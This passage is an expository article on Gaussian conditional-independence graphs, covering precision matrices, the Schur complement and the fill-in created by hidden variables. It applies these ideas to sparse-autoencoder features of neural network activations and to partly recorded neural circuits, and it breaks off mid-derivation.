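# Conditional independence between hidden features, and whether it can be read from neural network activations

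## Features, activations and graphs of conditional independence

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does from the quantities inside it. They usually start from its activations, the vector of numbers it computes at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). They commonly treat this vector as a blend of many features, which are variables such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog", each with a value on every input. An analyst with a large sample of activations, or of feature values computed from them, may want to know which features depend directly on each other and which are correlated only through other variables.

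The conditional-independence graph is a standard statistical tool for this kind of question, and biologists have long used it to look for regulatory links among genes. It is difficult to apply to neural networks mostly because researchers have no direct measurements of a network's features, whereas biologists measure the expression of each gene.

### The linear model of activations

The common working assumption is that features combine by addition. Suppose a network represents d features with values z = (z₁, z₂, …) at a layer whose activation vector x has m entries. Then

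x = Wz + noise = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + noise.

Each column wᵢ of the mixing matrix W is a feature direction. When feature i is active, it adds wᵢ, scaled by the value zᵢ, to the activations. The noise term is the part of the activations that the features don't account for. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) base their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, on this model.

Some direct evidence supports additivity. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activations for the third. Over ten such examples, the match was statistically significant in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. The sample is small, and the linear model is at best an approximation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues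 (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents continuous concepts such as temperature and colour along curved surfaces, which a single direction per concept does not describe well. Still, the methods that produce feature lists mostly assume the linear model.

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. When a network represents d features and d is larger than m, some feature directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. If the directions have length one, reading feature 1 by projecting x onto w₁ gives z₁ plus (w₁·w₂)z₂ plus a similar term for every other feature. With an overlap of 0.2 and a second feature at strength 5, the second feature adds 1 to the reading for feature 1, even on an input where feature 1 is absent.

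Superposition also leaves the equation x = Wz with infinitely many solutions, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. An analyst can still recover the features by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. The number of dimensions needed then depends heavily on the decoder. For a million features with a hundred active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical language model layer has 4,096 dimensions, which by these estimates is enough for a nonlinear decoder but not for a linear one.

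The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common nonlinear method. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, the SAE latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation vector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' absolute values. The paper's SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 latents, 32 for each dimension of the layer. The method assumes that the learned directions will align with the network's true feature directions, because the true directions are unknown and the training objective doesn't compare the two.

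### Direct and indirect dependence

Features are rarely independent. For this reason, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations, gives its features both correlations and a hierarchy. In its example, "golden retriever" sits under "dog" and "dog" under "animal", and a feature can be active only when the one above it is. All three features will correlate over a varied set of inputs. But once we know whether "dog" is active, "golden retriever" gives no further information about "animal", because if "dog" is active, "animal" must be too, and if "dog" is inactive, "golden retriever" must be too. "Golden retriever" and "animal" are therefore conditionally independent given "dog", and their correlation is entirely indirect.

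A conditional-independence graph shows this for a whole set of variables. Two variables are joined by an edge unless they are independent given all the others. For the hierarchy above, "dog" has an edge to each of the other two features, which have no edge between them.

When the variables are jointly Gaussian (normally distributed), the graph can be read from the precision matrix, K = Σ⁻¹. This is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each variable on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Uhler (2017), in *Gaussian Graphical Models*, proves that a zero entry in Σ means that the two variables are independent and, as a consequence, that a zero entry in K means that they are independent given all the others.

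1. Hold all variables except i and j fixed. The covariance matrix that remains for this pair is the inverse of the 2×2 block of K that belongs to i and j.
2. The off-diagonal entry of that inverse is −Kᵢⱼ / (KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ − Kᵢⱼ²), which is zero exactly when Kᵢⱼ is zero.
3. For Gaussian variables zero covariance is the same thing as independence, so the pair is independent given the rest exactly when Kᵢⱼ = 0.

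Rescaling the entry Kᵢⱼ of the inverse covariance matrix gives the partial correlation of the pair, −Kᵢⱼ / √(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ) (*Lattices of Graphical Gaussian Models with Symmetries*, 2011). *Robustly fitting Gaussian graphical models* (2022) uses an equivalent definition that needs no matrix inverse, the correlation between the residuals from regressing each of the two variables on all the variables outside the pair. Partial correlations are defined for any variables with finite variances and an invertible covariance matrix, but inferring conditional independence from a zero partial correlation relies on the Gaussian assumption. *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* (2012) examines when a similar inference is valid without that assumption.

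Three Gaussian variables A, B and C, each with variance 1, illustrate the difference between the two matrices. The correlation is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C.

```
         A      B      C                  A      B      C
    A    1     0.5    0.25           A   4/3   −2/3     0
Σ = B   0.5     1     0.5       K =  B  −2/3    5/3   −2/3
    C   0.25   0.5     1             C    0    −2/3    4/3
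```

A and C are correlated, but their entry in K is zero. The graph is the chain A – B – C. Regression gives the same result. The best linear prediction of either A or C from B is 0.5B, and the covariance of the residuals A − 0.5B and C − 0.5B is 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.

The partial correlation of A and C is zero because their correlation, 0.25, equals 0.5 × 0.5, the correlation that the path through B accounts for. With three variables, the partial correlation of A and C is their correlation minus that product, divided by a scale factor (here 0.75). This is the simplest case of a recursive formula that *Learning to Discover Sparse Graphical Models* (Belilovsky, Kastner and colleagues, 2017) applies to sets of any size. If A and C had a correlation of 0.4, their partial correlation would be 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2, and the graph would have a third edge.

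A cut-off on ordinary correlations cannot separate direct links from indirect ones. In a chain of three variables whose links have correlation 0.8, the two ends correlate at 0.64, more strongly than the direct neighbours in the example above. Bhalla and colleagues raise this problem for SAE latents, which may correlate because a third latent, or an unrecorded variable such as the topic of the text, connects them.

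An edge connects two variables "directly" only relative to the set of variables in the graph, since the definition conditions only on that set. An edge also does not mean that one variable causes the other. The review *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (Drton and Maathuis, 2016) explains that two causes of a common effect generally receive an edge even if neither influences the other. Suppose "the text is in French" and "the text is about baking" are independent, and both make "the text mentions brioche" more likely. Among texts that mention brioche, learning that a text is not about baking makes it more likely to be in French. The first two features are therefore dependent given the third, so the graph joins them.

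### Estimating the graph from data

With a finite sample, an analyst has only an estimate S of the covariance matrix. Sampling error alone makes almost every entry of the inverse of S nonzero. If there are more variables than observations, S has no inverse. The usual solution is to assume that the true graph is sparse, with few edges per variable, and to build that assumption into the estimate.

The graphical lasso does this for the whole matrix at once. It picks the positive definite K that minimises

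−log det K + tr(SK) + λ Σ|Kᵢⱼ|,

where the last Σ is a sum over entries. The first two terms measure how badly K fits the data (they are the negative Gaussian log-likelihood, up to constants). The third is a penalty on the size of the entries, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The nonzero entries left off the diagonal are the estimated edges. A larger λ gives a sparser graph, and the right value is not known in advance. Belilovsky and colleagues also point out that hubs, variables with very many neighbours, undermine the guarantees for penalties of this kind.

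The nodewise lasso, also called neighbourhood selection, regresses each variable on all the others, with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, and takes those with nonzero coefficients as that variable's neighbours. This works because in the Gaussian case the coefficient of variable j in the regression for variable i is −Kᵢⱼ / Kᵢᵢ, which is zero exactly when there is no edge between them. In the chain above, the regression of A on B and C has coefficients 0.5 and 0. With real data, only one of the regressions for i and j may select the edge between them. An "and" rule keeps the edge only if both regressions select it, and an "or" rule keeps it if either does. Drton and Maathuis note that the nodewise lasso and the graphical lasso need different conditions to find the right graph, and that in some Gaussian examples only the nodewise lasso finds it.

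Neither method should be expected to recover the graph accurately. Drton and Maathuis ran the nodewise method on expression data for 87 genes of the bacterium *E. coli*, with 804 samples, after a transformation that relaxes the Gaussian assumption. The estimated graph had 352 edges, which included 24 of the 124 interactions already known among these genes. A random choice of 352 edges would include at least 24 of these with a probability of about 0.00015, so the method had found real signal. But it missed about four-fifths of the known interactions, even though every variable in the graph could be measured.

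Work on language models has started to use the same tools on a far larger scale. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that SAE latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B are active together in clusters, which raises the question of how the latents depend on one another. The forum post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* describes a nodewise lasso on an SAE with about 131,000 latents for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Because that many latents form more than eight billion pairs, the procedure first uses correlations to narrow down the candidate neighbours of each latent. According to the post, the output is not a true precision graph, since SAE latents are not Gaussian. The conference paper *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* turns a similar combination of screening, nodewise lasso and resampling into a general estimator.

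### Missing, mixed and estimated features

Even with unlimited data and perfectly Gaussian variables, it would remain unclear how such a graph relates to the graph among the network's features. Marginalisation means integrating out the unobserved variables, which leaves the distribution of the rest. When people discuss activations, they tend to use the word for three different situations, and whether a sparse graph among the features is still visible depends on the situation.

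In the simplest case, the analyst has the true values of some features, such as the language and topic of each text, but not of others, such as its formality. The nodes of the estimated graph are then real features, so the analyst can compare its edges one by one with those of the full graph. In the chain A – B – C, for example, the analyst might have A and C but not B. Leaving out features in this way is marginalisation in the textbook sense, and for Gaussian variables a matrix formula, the Schur complement, gives its exact effect on K.

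An analyst who has only the activations x is in a worse position, because every feature is hidden and the analyst sees only their mixtures. Marginalising the features out of the joint distribution of z and x leaves a distribution over the entries of x. A graph estimated from that distribution has those entries as its nodes, whereas the analyst wanted a graph of the features. This mismatch arises even without superposition, when there are exactly as many features as dimensions and no information is lost. To recover the feature graph, the analyst has to learn something about W as well as about the dependence among the features.

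Most published feature graphs fit neither of these cases, because they use features estimated from the mixtures. Their nodes are SAE latents, which an encoder computes from x, and a latent may match one true feature, blend several or capture part of one. Korznikov and colleagues measured how often latents match true features, using artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, three of the four SAE designs recovered between 7% and 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Most of the missed features were rare. In language models, missing some features may be unavoidable, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that an SAE always has fewer latents than the model has features. A graph over latents can therefore both omit features and mix them imperfectly.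 The encoder can also add dependence. In the widely used TopK design, exactly k latents are active on any input, so one latent can become active only if another becomes inactive, even if the underlying features are unrelated.

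## What dropping variables does to the graph

When an analyst has the true values of only some features, the covariances among those features are the same as in the full set. If O stands for the recorded variables and H for the hidden ones, the covariance matrix of the recorded variables is Σ_OO, which is the full matrix Σ with the rows and columns of H deleted. The same deletion doesn't work for the precision matrix, because each of its entries is conditional on all the other variables in the set, and the set no longer includes H.

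### The Schur complement

With the recorded variables listed first, the full precision matrix has four blocks:

```
K =   K_OO   K_OH
      K_HO   K_HH
```

Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent Variable Graphical Model Selection via Convex Optimization*, write the precision matrix of the recorded variables in terms of these blocks:

K̃ = (Σ_OO)⁻¹ = K_OO − K_OH K_HH⁻¹ K_HO.

The expression on the right is the Schur complement. It follows from integrating the hidden variables out of the joint density (with all means set to zero).

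1. The joint density is proportional to exp(−Q/2), where Q = x_Oᵀ K_OO x_O + 2 x_Hᵀ K_HO x_O + x_Hᵀ K_HH x_H.
2. Completing the square turns the last two terms of Q into (x_H + μ)ᵀ K_HH (x_H + μ) − x_Oᵀ K_OH K_HH⁻¹ K_HO x_O, where μ = K_HH⁻¹ K_HO x_O.
3. Integrating over x_H turns the squared term into a constant, because shifting a Gaussian by μ doesn't change its integral. The exponent that remains is −½ x_Oᵀ (K_OO − K_OH K_HH⁻¹ K_HO) x_O, which belongs to a Gaussian with precision matrix K̃.

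The analyst wants K_OO, the precision matrix of the recorded variables given the hidden ones. Its off-diagonal entries are nonzero only where the full graph has an edge. The second term is the effect of marginalisation. Its outer factors, K_OH and K_HO, contain the links between recorded and hidden variables, and its middle factor, K_HH⁻¹, is the covariance matrix of the hidden variables given the recorded ones.

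The diagonal entries of the second term are never negative, so marginalisation never raises the diagonal entries of the precision matrix. The reciprocal of each diagonal entry is the variance left in its variable after the best prediction from the others. Dropping variables makes that prediction worse or leaves it unchanged.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the rank of the second term, its number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed the number of hidden variables. They conclude that K̃ is generally not sparse even when K_OO is, and that standard methods for estimating sparse graphs "are not useful" when applied directly to the recorded variables. This conclusion is too pessimistic for some graphs, because the amount of sparsity lost depends on where the hidden variables are in the graph and how strong their links are.

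### Which edges appear

When there is only one hidden variable h, the formula for a single entry is

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − Kᵢₕ Kₕⱼ / Kₕₕ.

The correction is nonzero exactly when h has an edge to both i and j. Dropping a variable therefore joins all of its neighbours to one another. Dropping several variables one at a time, in any order, gives the same K̃, so the rule extends to any number of them. **Two recorded variables gain an edge when a path in the full graph connects them through hidden variables only**, unless the contributions cancel exactly. If two recorded variables have neither such a path nor a direct edge between them, their entry in K̃ is exactly zero.

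Numerical analysts call these new entries fill-in, because the same step in Gaussian elimination turns zeros of a sparse matrix into nonzeros. Electrical engineers use the formula to remove the internal nodes of a circuit. Two terminals then have an effective resistor between them if current can flow from one to the other through removed nodes alone.

Dropping a variable damages the graph most when that variable is a hub, as in this example with three leaves. The hub H might be a score for how much a text is about cooking. The leaves L1, L2 and L3 are scores for three subjects, and each score depends directly only on H. The left matrix is the full K, and the right matrix is K̃, after H is dropped.

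```
       H     L1    L2    L3               L1     L2     L3
H      1   −0.5  −0.5  −0.5
L1   −0.5    1     0     0         L1    0.75  −0.25  −0.25
L2   −0.5    0     1     0         L2   −0.25   0.75  −0.25
L3   −0.5    0     0     1         L3   −0.25  −0.25   0.75
```

In the full graph, no two leaves share an edge. Dropping the hub lowers each diagonal entry of the leaves' precision matrix from 1 to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each off-diagonal entry from 0 to −0.25. Every pair of leaves then has a partial correlation of 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, and the graph is a triangle. This is the correct conditional-independence graph for the three leaves alone, so even a perfect estimate would include those edges.

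Dropping L3 instead of H would add no edges, because L3 has only one neighbour. It would only raise the partial correlation between the hub and each remaining leaf from 0.5 to about 0.58. In general, dropping a variable with k neighbours adds at most k(k−1)/2 edges, and fewer if some of those neighbours already share an edge.

Losing variables from a chain does much less damage to the graph than losing a hub. Suppose each link in the chain A – B – C – D – E has a correlation of 0.5, and the analyst loses B and D. Each lost variable has two neighbours and so adds one edge, A – C for B and C – E for D, which leaves the shorter chain A – C – E. A and C correlate at 0.25, as do C and E. A and E correlate at 0.0625, the product of those two correlations, so the path through C accounts for it without a direct edge. The number of edges per variable has hardly changed, although two-fifths of the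 variables are missing. But the links are weaker, and neither edge was in the original graph.

Most graphs lie between these extremes. If every other variable on a square grid is hidden, in a chessboard pattern, each recorded variable loses its four hidden neighbours and gains edges to eight recorded ones. The new graph is denser but still sparse, because no two hidden variables are neighbours. When hidden variables are neighbours, paths through long sequences of them can add edges between distant recorded variables.

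The number of edges can grow quickly as more variables are hidden. In a large random graph where each variable has 10 neighbours on average, hiding a random 5% of the variables roughly doubles the number of edges, because each remaining variable keeps about 9.5 of its neighbours and gains about as many new ones. Above 10%, each hidden variable has more than one hidden neighbour on average, and a single connected cluster forms that contains a fixed share of the hidden variables, however large the graph is. All recorded variables with an edge to this cluster become joined to one another. With 20% of the variables hidden, about 64% of pairs of recorded variables are joined, and with half hidden, about 99% are.

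These counts include edges of any strength, and many of the edges are very weak. If the diagonal of K is 1 and the entries along a path are about 0.1, the path contributes about 0.01 when it runs through one hidden variable and about 0.001 when it runs through two.

### Edges that vanish

Marginalisation can also hide a true edge. Suppose that L1 and L2, in the hub example, have a direct link with an entry of +0.25 in K. A positive entry means a negative partial correlation, here −0.25. The hub pushes the two leaves in the same direction, while the direct link pushes them apart. Without the hub, their entry is

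0.25 − (−0.5)(−0.5) / 1 = 0,

and the edge is gone. L3 meanwhile still gains an edge to each of the other two, with partial correlations of 1/3. The full graph has exactly one edge among the leaves, L1 – L2, and the recorded graph has the other two possible edges and lacks that one.

Partial cancellation can be just as misleading, because the edge can remain but change sign. With a direct entry of +0.1, the partial correlation of L1 and L2 is −0.1 in the full set and +0.2 without the hub.

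A true edge can disappear through cancellation only if some off-diagonal entry of K is positive. If none is, every path through hidden variables contributes to K̃ᵢⱼ with the same sign as the direct link. Even when cancellation is possible, exact cancellation has probability zero if the entries of K vary freely and are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

One common structure produces exact cancellation every time, however. Let A and B be independent, and let C = aA + bB + noise, where the noise has variance s. Then K has the entry ab/s for A and B, −a/s for A and C, −b/s for B and C, and 1/s on the diagonal for C. Dropping C gives

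ab/s − (a/s)(b/s) / (1/s) = 0

for any values of a, b and s. This is the Gaussian counterpart of the earlier brioche example: the edge between the two causes goes when their common effect goes. A reader who takes edges as signs of influence would be better off with the smaller graph here. Relative to the full conditional-independence graph, it is still a missing edge.

### What survives exactly

Two properties of the full graph come through marginalisation intact, and neither depends on the strengths of the links.

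If the full graph falls into separate components, the recorded graph has no edges between those components either, because fill-in only adds edges between features that a path already connects. An analyst who finds an edge between two groups of recorded features can therefore infer, sampling error aside, that some path in the full graph connects the groups.

Separation by recorded variables also survives when other variables are dropped. In the notation of Drton and Maathuis, a set C separates A from B when every path between them contains a member of C, and A and B are then independent given C. This independence involves only the variables in A, B and C, so dropping others does not affect it. Their example has five variables with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. Variable 3 separates 1 and 2 from 4 and 5. As long as 3 is recorded, dropping any of the others creates no edge between the two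 groups. Dropping 1 adds no edges at all, since its neighbours 2 and 3 already share one. Dropping 3 joins 4 to both 1 and 2, while 5 remains joined only to 4.

Barring cancellation, the recorded graph contains every true edge among the recorded variables plus the fill-in. A missing edge is therefore good evidence that the pair has no direct link in the full graph, but an edge could come from a direct link, a path through hidden variables, or both. The path rule is not limited to Gaussian variables, because the separation argument holds for any distribution in which separation in the graph implies independence.

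### How strong the added edges can be

Dropping a hub with many leaves adds many edges, but they must be weak. Suppose a hub has n leaves, and K has 1 in each diagonal entry and −c in each entry linking the hub to a leaf.

1. Dropping all the leaves would leave the hub with precision 1 − nc². A precision must be positive, so c² < 1/n.
2. Dropping the hub gives each leaf the diagonal entry 1 − c² and each pair of leaves the entry −c². The partial correlation of each pair is c² / (1 − c²).
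3. Since c² is below 1/n, this partial correlation is below (1/n) / (1 − 1/n) = 1/(n − 1).

With two leaves the bound is 1, which is no restriction. With three it is 0.5, and the example above reached 0.33. With 100 it is about 0.01. The same bound applies to any n variables, in a hub or not, that all have the same positive partial correlation with one another. That value must be below 1/(n − 1), or the precision matrix would not be positive definite.

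This happens because the other leaves can substitute for the missing hub. When an analyst conditions on 98 of them, their average is a good estimate of the hub, so each of the remaining two leaves adds little information about the other. With only one other leaf to condition on, the estimate is poor, and much of the dependence that the hub creates between the two leaves remains.

The ordinary correlations need not be small. In every row of this table, the leaves correlate with each other at 0.5, which makes the partial correlation exactly 1/n.

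| Leaves of the hidden hub | Edges added | Partial correlation of each pair | Samples needed to put it two standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | about 40 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.1 | about 400 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.01 | about 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.001 | about 4 million |

A fixed cut-off on the size of partial correlations can remove the fill-in from broad hubs. A cut-off of 0.05 deletes every edge that an equal-leaved hub with 21 or more leaves can create. But a hidden variable with two neighbours can give them a partial correlation of 0.3 or 0.8, which the cut-off would keep. A direct link can produce the same values, so the value of K̃ᵢⱼ does not show which of the two it came from.

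Breadth here means the number of links of similar strength. If a hub has 100 leaves, two with c = 0.6 and 98 with c = 0.05, dropping the hub gives the two strong leaves a partial correlation of 0.56. A strong and a weak leaf get about 0.04, and two weak leaves get about 0.0025. A cut-off of 0.05 would keep the false edge between the two strong leaves and delete the other 4,949.

Cut-offs also delete weak true edges. The links between a hub and n equal leaves must each be weaker than 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 leaves, so when the hub is recorded, a strict cut-off can remove all of its real edges. There may also be no natural place to put the cut-off. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) shows this in simulated neurons, though it is not about hidden neurons. Its algorithm scores each neuron's influence on every other neuron, and the resulting matrix is typically almost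 fully connected, so the number of edges in the inferred network depends on the cut-off.

Weak fill-in becomes easier to detect as the sample grows. Sampling error in a partial correlation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, while fill-in stays the same size because it is a property of the recorded variables' joint distribution. With enough data, a test will therefore correctly reject the hypothesis that the partial correlation is zero. Correcting for half a million pairwise tests would raise the sample sizes in the table less than tenfold. Penalised estimators such as the graphical lasso have the same problem if the analyst lowers the penalty λ as the sample grows, as is usual. An analyst of a language model can easily collect millions of tokens, and although neighbouring tokens are not independent samples, fill-in from hubs with hundreds of leaves could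 be detected.

An analyst can screen out such edges by testing whether a partial correlation exceeds some fixed size, rather than whether it differs from zero. Under extra assumptions, the analyst can instead estimate the hidden variables' contribution and subtract it.

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they jointly estimate how neurons respond to stimuli and how they influence each other. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* shows that common procedures for fitting such models typically produce systematic errors. When the data did not determine the parameters uniquely, the estimates were biased, not just more scattered. More recordings would reduce the scatter, but the estimates would still center on the wrong value.

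### Simulated networks with unrecorded neurons

The hub examples have one hidden variable each. A real dataset may lack many variables whose small contributions add up, and an SAE that misses features creates a similar problem. Most neuroscience experiments record only a small part of a circuit, so neuroscientists have studied the effect in simulated networks, where they can compare the inferred connections with the known ones.

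Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, modelled neurons that fire at random, at rates set by the recent spikes of the neurons connected to them. They derived the effective interaction between two recorded neurons, which is the second neuron's response to a spike from the first when the rest of the network is unobserved. It equals the true interaction plus a contribution from every directed path from the first neuron to the second through hidden neurons only. The formula resembles the Schur complement because the total contribution from these paths is a product of the links into the hidden network, the hidden network's own response and the links back out.

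Unlike the edges in a graph based on the precision matrix, these interactions have a direction, and a hidden neuron contributes only if it passes a signal from one recorded neuron to the other. A hidden neuron that drives both without receiving input from either creates no effective interaction at this level of approximation, but it would add an edge to the precision-matrix graph. Brinkman and colleagues treat such shared input as noise and leave its further effects for later work.

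A circuit of three neurons shows how large the distortion can be. Neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2. With the strengths used in the paper, the direct effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2 has a total weight of +1. If neuron 3 is hidden, the path through it adds 2 × (−2) / 1.9, or about −2.1, so the effective weight is about −1.1. The 1.9 reflects neuron 3's tendency to fall silent after firing. Neuron 1's effect on neuron 2 starts out excitatory and turns inhibitory, because the signal through neuron 3 arrives later. A circuit with two hidden neurons produced nearly the same effective interaction, so even a perfect measurement of that interaction would not determine the structure of the hidden part.

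For larger networks, Brinkman and colleagues used 1,000 neurons with 20% of the possible connections present, which is about 200 inputs per neuron. The weights were random with an average of zero. Between 10 and 999 of the neurons counted as recorded. The paper compares two ways of setting the typical size of a nonzero weight:

- **Weak coupling:** J₀/200, or at most 0.005 in these simulations.
- **Strong coupling:** J₀/√200, or at most about 0.07.

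The constant J₀ ranged from 0.25 to 1. The error was the root-mean-square difference between the effective and true weights, divided by the root-mean-square true weight. With weak coupling, the error was almost negligible, even when nearly all the neurons were hidden. With strong coupling, it reached about 50%.

The gap comes from how small contributions add up. Under strong coupling in a network of N neurons, a typical direct weight is of order 1/√N. A path through one hidden neuron multiplies two weights and contributes about 1/N. There are about N such paths, with random signs, so their sum is about √N × 1/N = 1/√N, the same order as the direct weight. Under weak coupling, direct weights are of order 1/N, each path contributes about 1/N², and the sum is smaller than the direct weight by a factor of about √N.

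For strong coupling, paths through a few hidden neurons give a relative error of roughly

g√(1 − f) × (1 + 1.5 g²(1 − f)),

where f is the fraction of neurons recorded and g combines the strength of the connections with the responsiveness of the neurons. At the strongest coupling in the simulations g is about 0.37. The formula then gives an error of 12% with 90% of the neurons recorded, 29% with half recorded and 44% with almost none. The simulated values were somewhat higher when few neurons were recorded, since longer paths add to the error. The size of the network does not appear in the formula. Recording 100 neurons out of 1,000 is as bad as recording 1,000 out of 10,000.

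These are errors in typical strength, and the errors in the graph itself are worse. When only three of the 1,000 neurons were recorded, effective interactions appeared between pairs with no direct connection. Of the four true connections among the three neurons, three changed only slightly, and one changed from purely excitatory to excitatory followed by inhibitory. Brinkman and colleagues explain that an effective interaction is zero only if no path connects the two neurons, which is very unlikely in a large random network. The results were similar when each neuron was wholly excitatory or wholly inhibitory, and in a "small world" network with mostly local connections.

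The paper computes effective interactions from an approximate formula and assumes that an experimenter could measure them without error, so a real experiment would add estimation error. *Statistically inferred neuronal connections in subsampled neural networks* (2024) reports that the connections inferred from partly recorded networks correlate strongly with the plain covariances of the spike trains. Conditioning on the recorded neurons is supposed to separate direct links from mere correlation, but it seems to do this less well when many neurons are missing.

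Huang (2015), in *Effects of hidden nodes on network structure inference*, used a method much closer to a precision matrix. The inferred coupling between two binary (±1) neurons was the negative of their entry in the inverse covariance matrix. If two neurons have no direct link but each is coupled to the same hidden neuron with strength 0.5, Huang's formula for an unbiased hidden neuron gives an inferred coupling of 0.22. The inferred coupling falls to 0.10 when the path between them runs through two hidden neurons in a row, and to 0.05 with three. This is the same decay with path length as in the Gaussian case.

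Huang then simulated networks of 100 neurons with about 10 connections each and took 100,000 samples from each. The error in the inferred couplings rose with the number of hidden neurons and came mainly from pairs with weak connections or none. Strong connections were still recognisable, although the method overestimated the strong positive ones. Most of the false couplings were small, which favours using a cut-off. Part of the error comes from the method, which is an approximation for binary variables and is accurate only when couplings are weak. Biasing the hidden neurons towards one state reduced the error, because a variable that rarely changes has little influence on how others vary together.

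Dropping variables has much less effect when their links to the remaining variables are weak. These links enter the Schur complement twice, on the way in and on the way out, so halving them cuts the correction to a quarter. In Huang's simulations, halving all couplings that involved a hidden neuron lowered the error, and doubling them raised it. Chen and Yang (2024), in *Maximum Caliber Infers Effective Coupling and Response from Spiking Networks*, found a similar pattern when they simulated five neurons and analysed the spikes of three, two excitatory and one inhibitory. They estimated each coupling from how much a recent spike in one neuron changed the firing rate of another while the third was silent. The inferred signs and relative weights were still correct when the connections to the two hidden neurons were half as strong as those among the recorded ones, but the match got worse with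 stronger hidden connections. Two hidden neurons are a weak test, since the damage in Brinkman and colleagues' networks came from hundreds of small contributions.

Data on how a system changes over time can help considerably. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) fits a neural network to the motion of a system and infers from it which parts act directly on each other. The method was tested with 10% or 30% of the nodes hidden, using three random selections for each percentage. In a system of masses joined by springs, it recovered the connections among the remaining nodes perfectly every time. It was less reliable in a network of FitzHugh–Nagumo units, a simplified model of neurons, where it scored 0.95, 0.97 and 0.05 with 10% hidden (1 is perfect) and averaged 0.69 with 30% hidden. The successes are probably due to timing, since a direct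 push acts at once, while a push through a hidden mass has to move that mass first. Samples without a time order don't contain this clue. When the velocities of the masses were missing instead of whole nodes, the method's score fell to 0.05.

Recording a larger share of the network reduces the error, but slowly. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) infers couplings in the worm *C. elegans* from 189 of its 302 neurons. The paper acknowledges that these couplings mix direct effects with effects that pass through unrecorded neurons, but argues that the high coverage substantially reduces this bias. Brinkman and colleagues' formula suggests a more modest gain. With 63% of the neurons recorded (f = 0.63), the factor √(1 − f) is 0.61, so the error would be about 40% lower than with almost no coverage. This estimate is rough because the worm's wiring is not random.

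An easier way to extend coverage is to record different groups of neurons in turn. The precision matrix of the whole network depends only on the covariance of each pair, so it is enough to record each pair together in some session. *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* uses this idea to recover the connections in simulated networks of thousands of neurons from heavily subsampled activity, and *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) combines sessions in a similar way. Neither approach helps with a neuron that no session records.

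## What mixing features into activations does to the graph

When an analyst has only the activations, the nodes of the estimated graph are neurons, the individual entries of the activation vector. This neuron graph is related to the feature graph only through the mixing matrix W. The feature graph is not part of the neuron graph, so deleting false edges from the neuron graph can't uncover it.

### A joint graph of features and neurons

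Suppose the features z are Gaussian with mean zero and precision matrix Θ, so that the zeros of Θ are the missing edges of the feature graph. The activations are x = Wz + noise, and the noise in each neuron is independent with variance σ². The joint density of x and z is then proportional to exp(−Q/2), where

Q = zᵀΘz + (x − Wz)ᵀ(x − Wz)/σ².

Multiplying out the second term and collecting the products gives the joint precision matrix:

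```
            x              z
x         I/σ²          −W/σ²
z        −Wᵀ/σ²      Θ + WᵀW/σ²
```

The top-left block is diagonal, so the features account for all the dependence among the neurons, and no two neurons share an edge as long as the features are in the graph. Each neuron has an edge to every feature whose direction has a nonzero entry at that neuron. The bottom-right block is Θ plus a term that depends on W, and this term matters when an analyst infers features from activations.

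Marginalising all the features, with the Schur complement, leaves the precision matrix of the neurons:

I/σ² − W(Θ + WᵀW/σ²)⁻¹Wᵀ/σ⁴ = (WΘ⁻¹Wᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹.

The features have covariance Θ⁻¹, so Wz has covariance WΘ⁻¹Wᵀ. The noise adds σ²I, so the activations have covariance WΘ⁻¹Wᵀ + σ²I, and their precision matrix is the inverse of that sum.

Two neurons gain an edge when a path through features connects them. A single feature joins every pair of neurons if its direction has a nonzero entry at every neuron, barring exact cancellation. The neuron graph is therefore usually complete, even if the feature graph has no edges.

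### When each neuron carries one feature

The mildest case is W = I, where each neuron holds exactly one feature plus noise. Without the noise, the neuron graph would be the feature graph. Take the earlier chain A – B – C, with correlations of 0.5 along the links and 0.25 between the ends, and add noise of variance 0.5 to each neuron. The noise raises every variance from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the covariances alone. Given neuron B, the covariance of neurons A and C is

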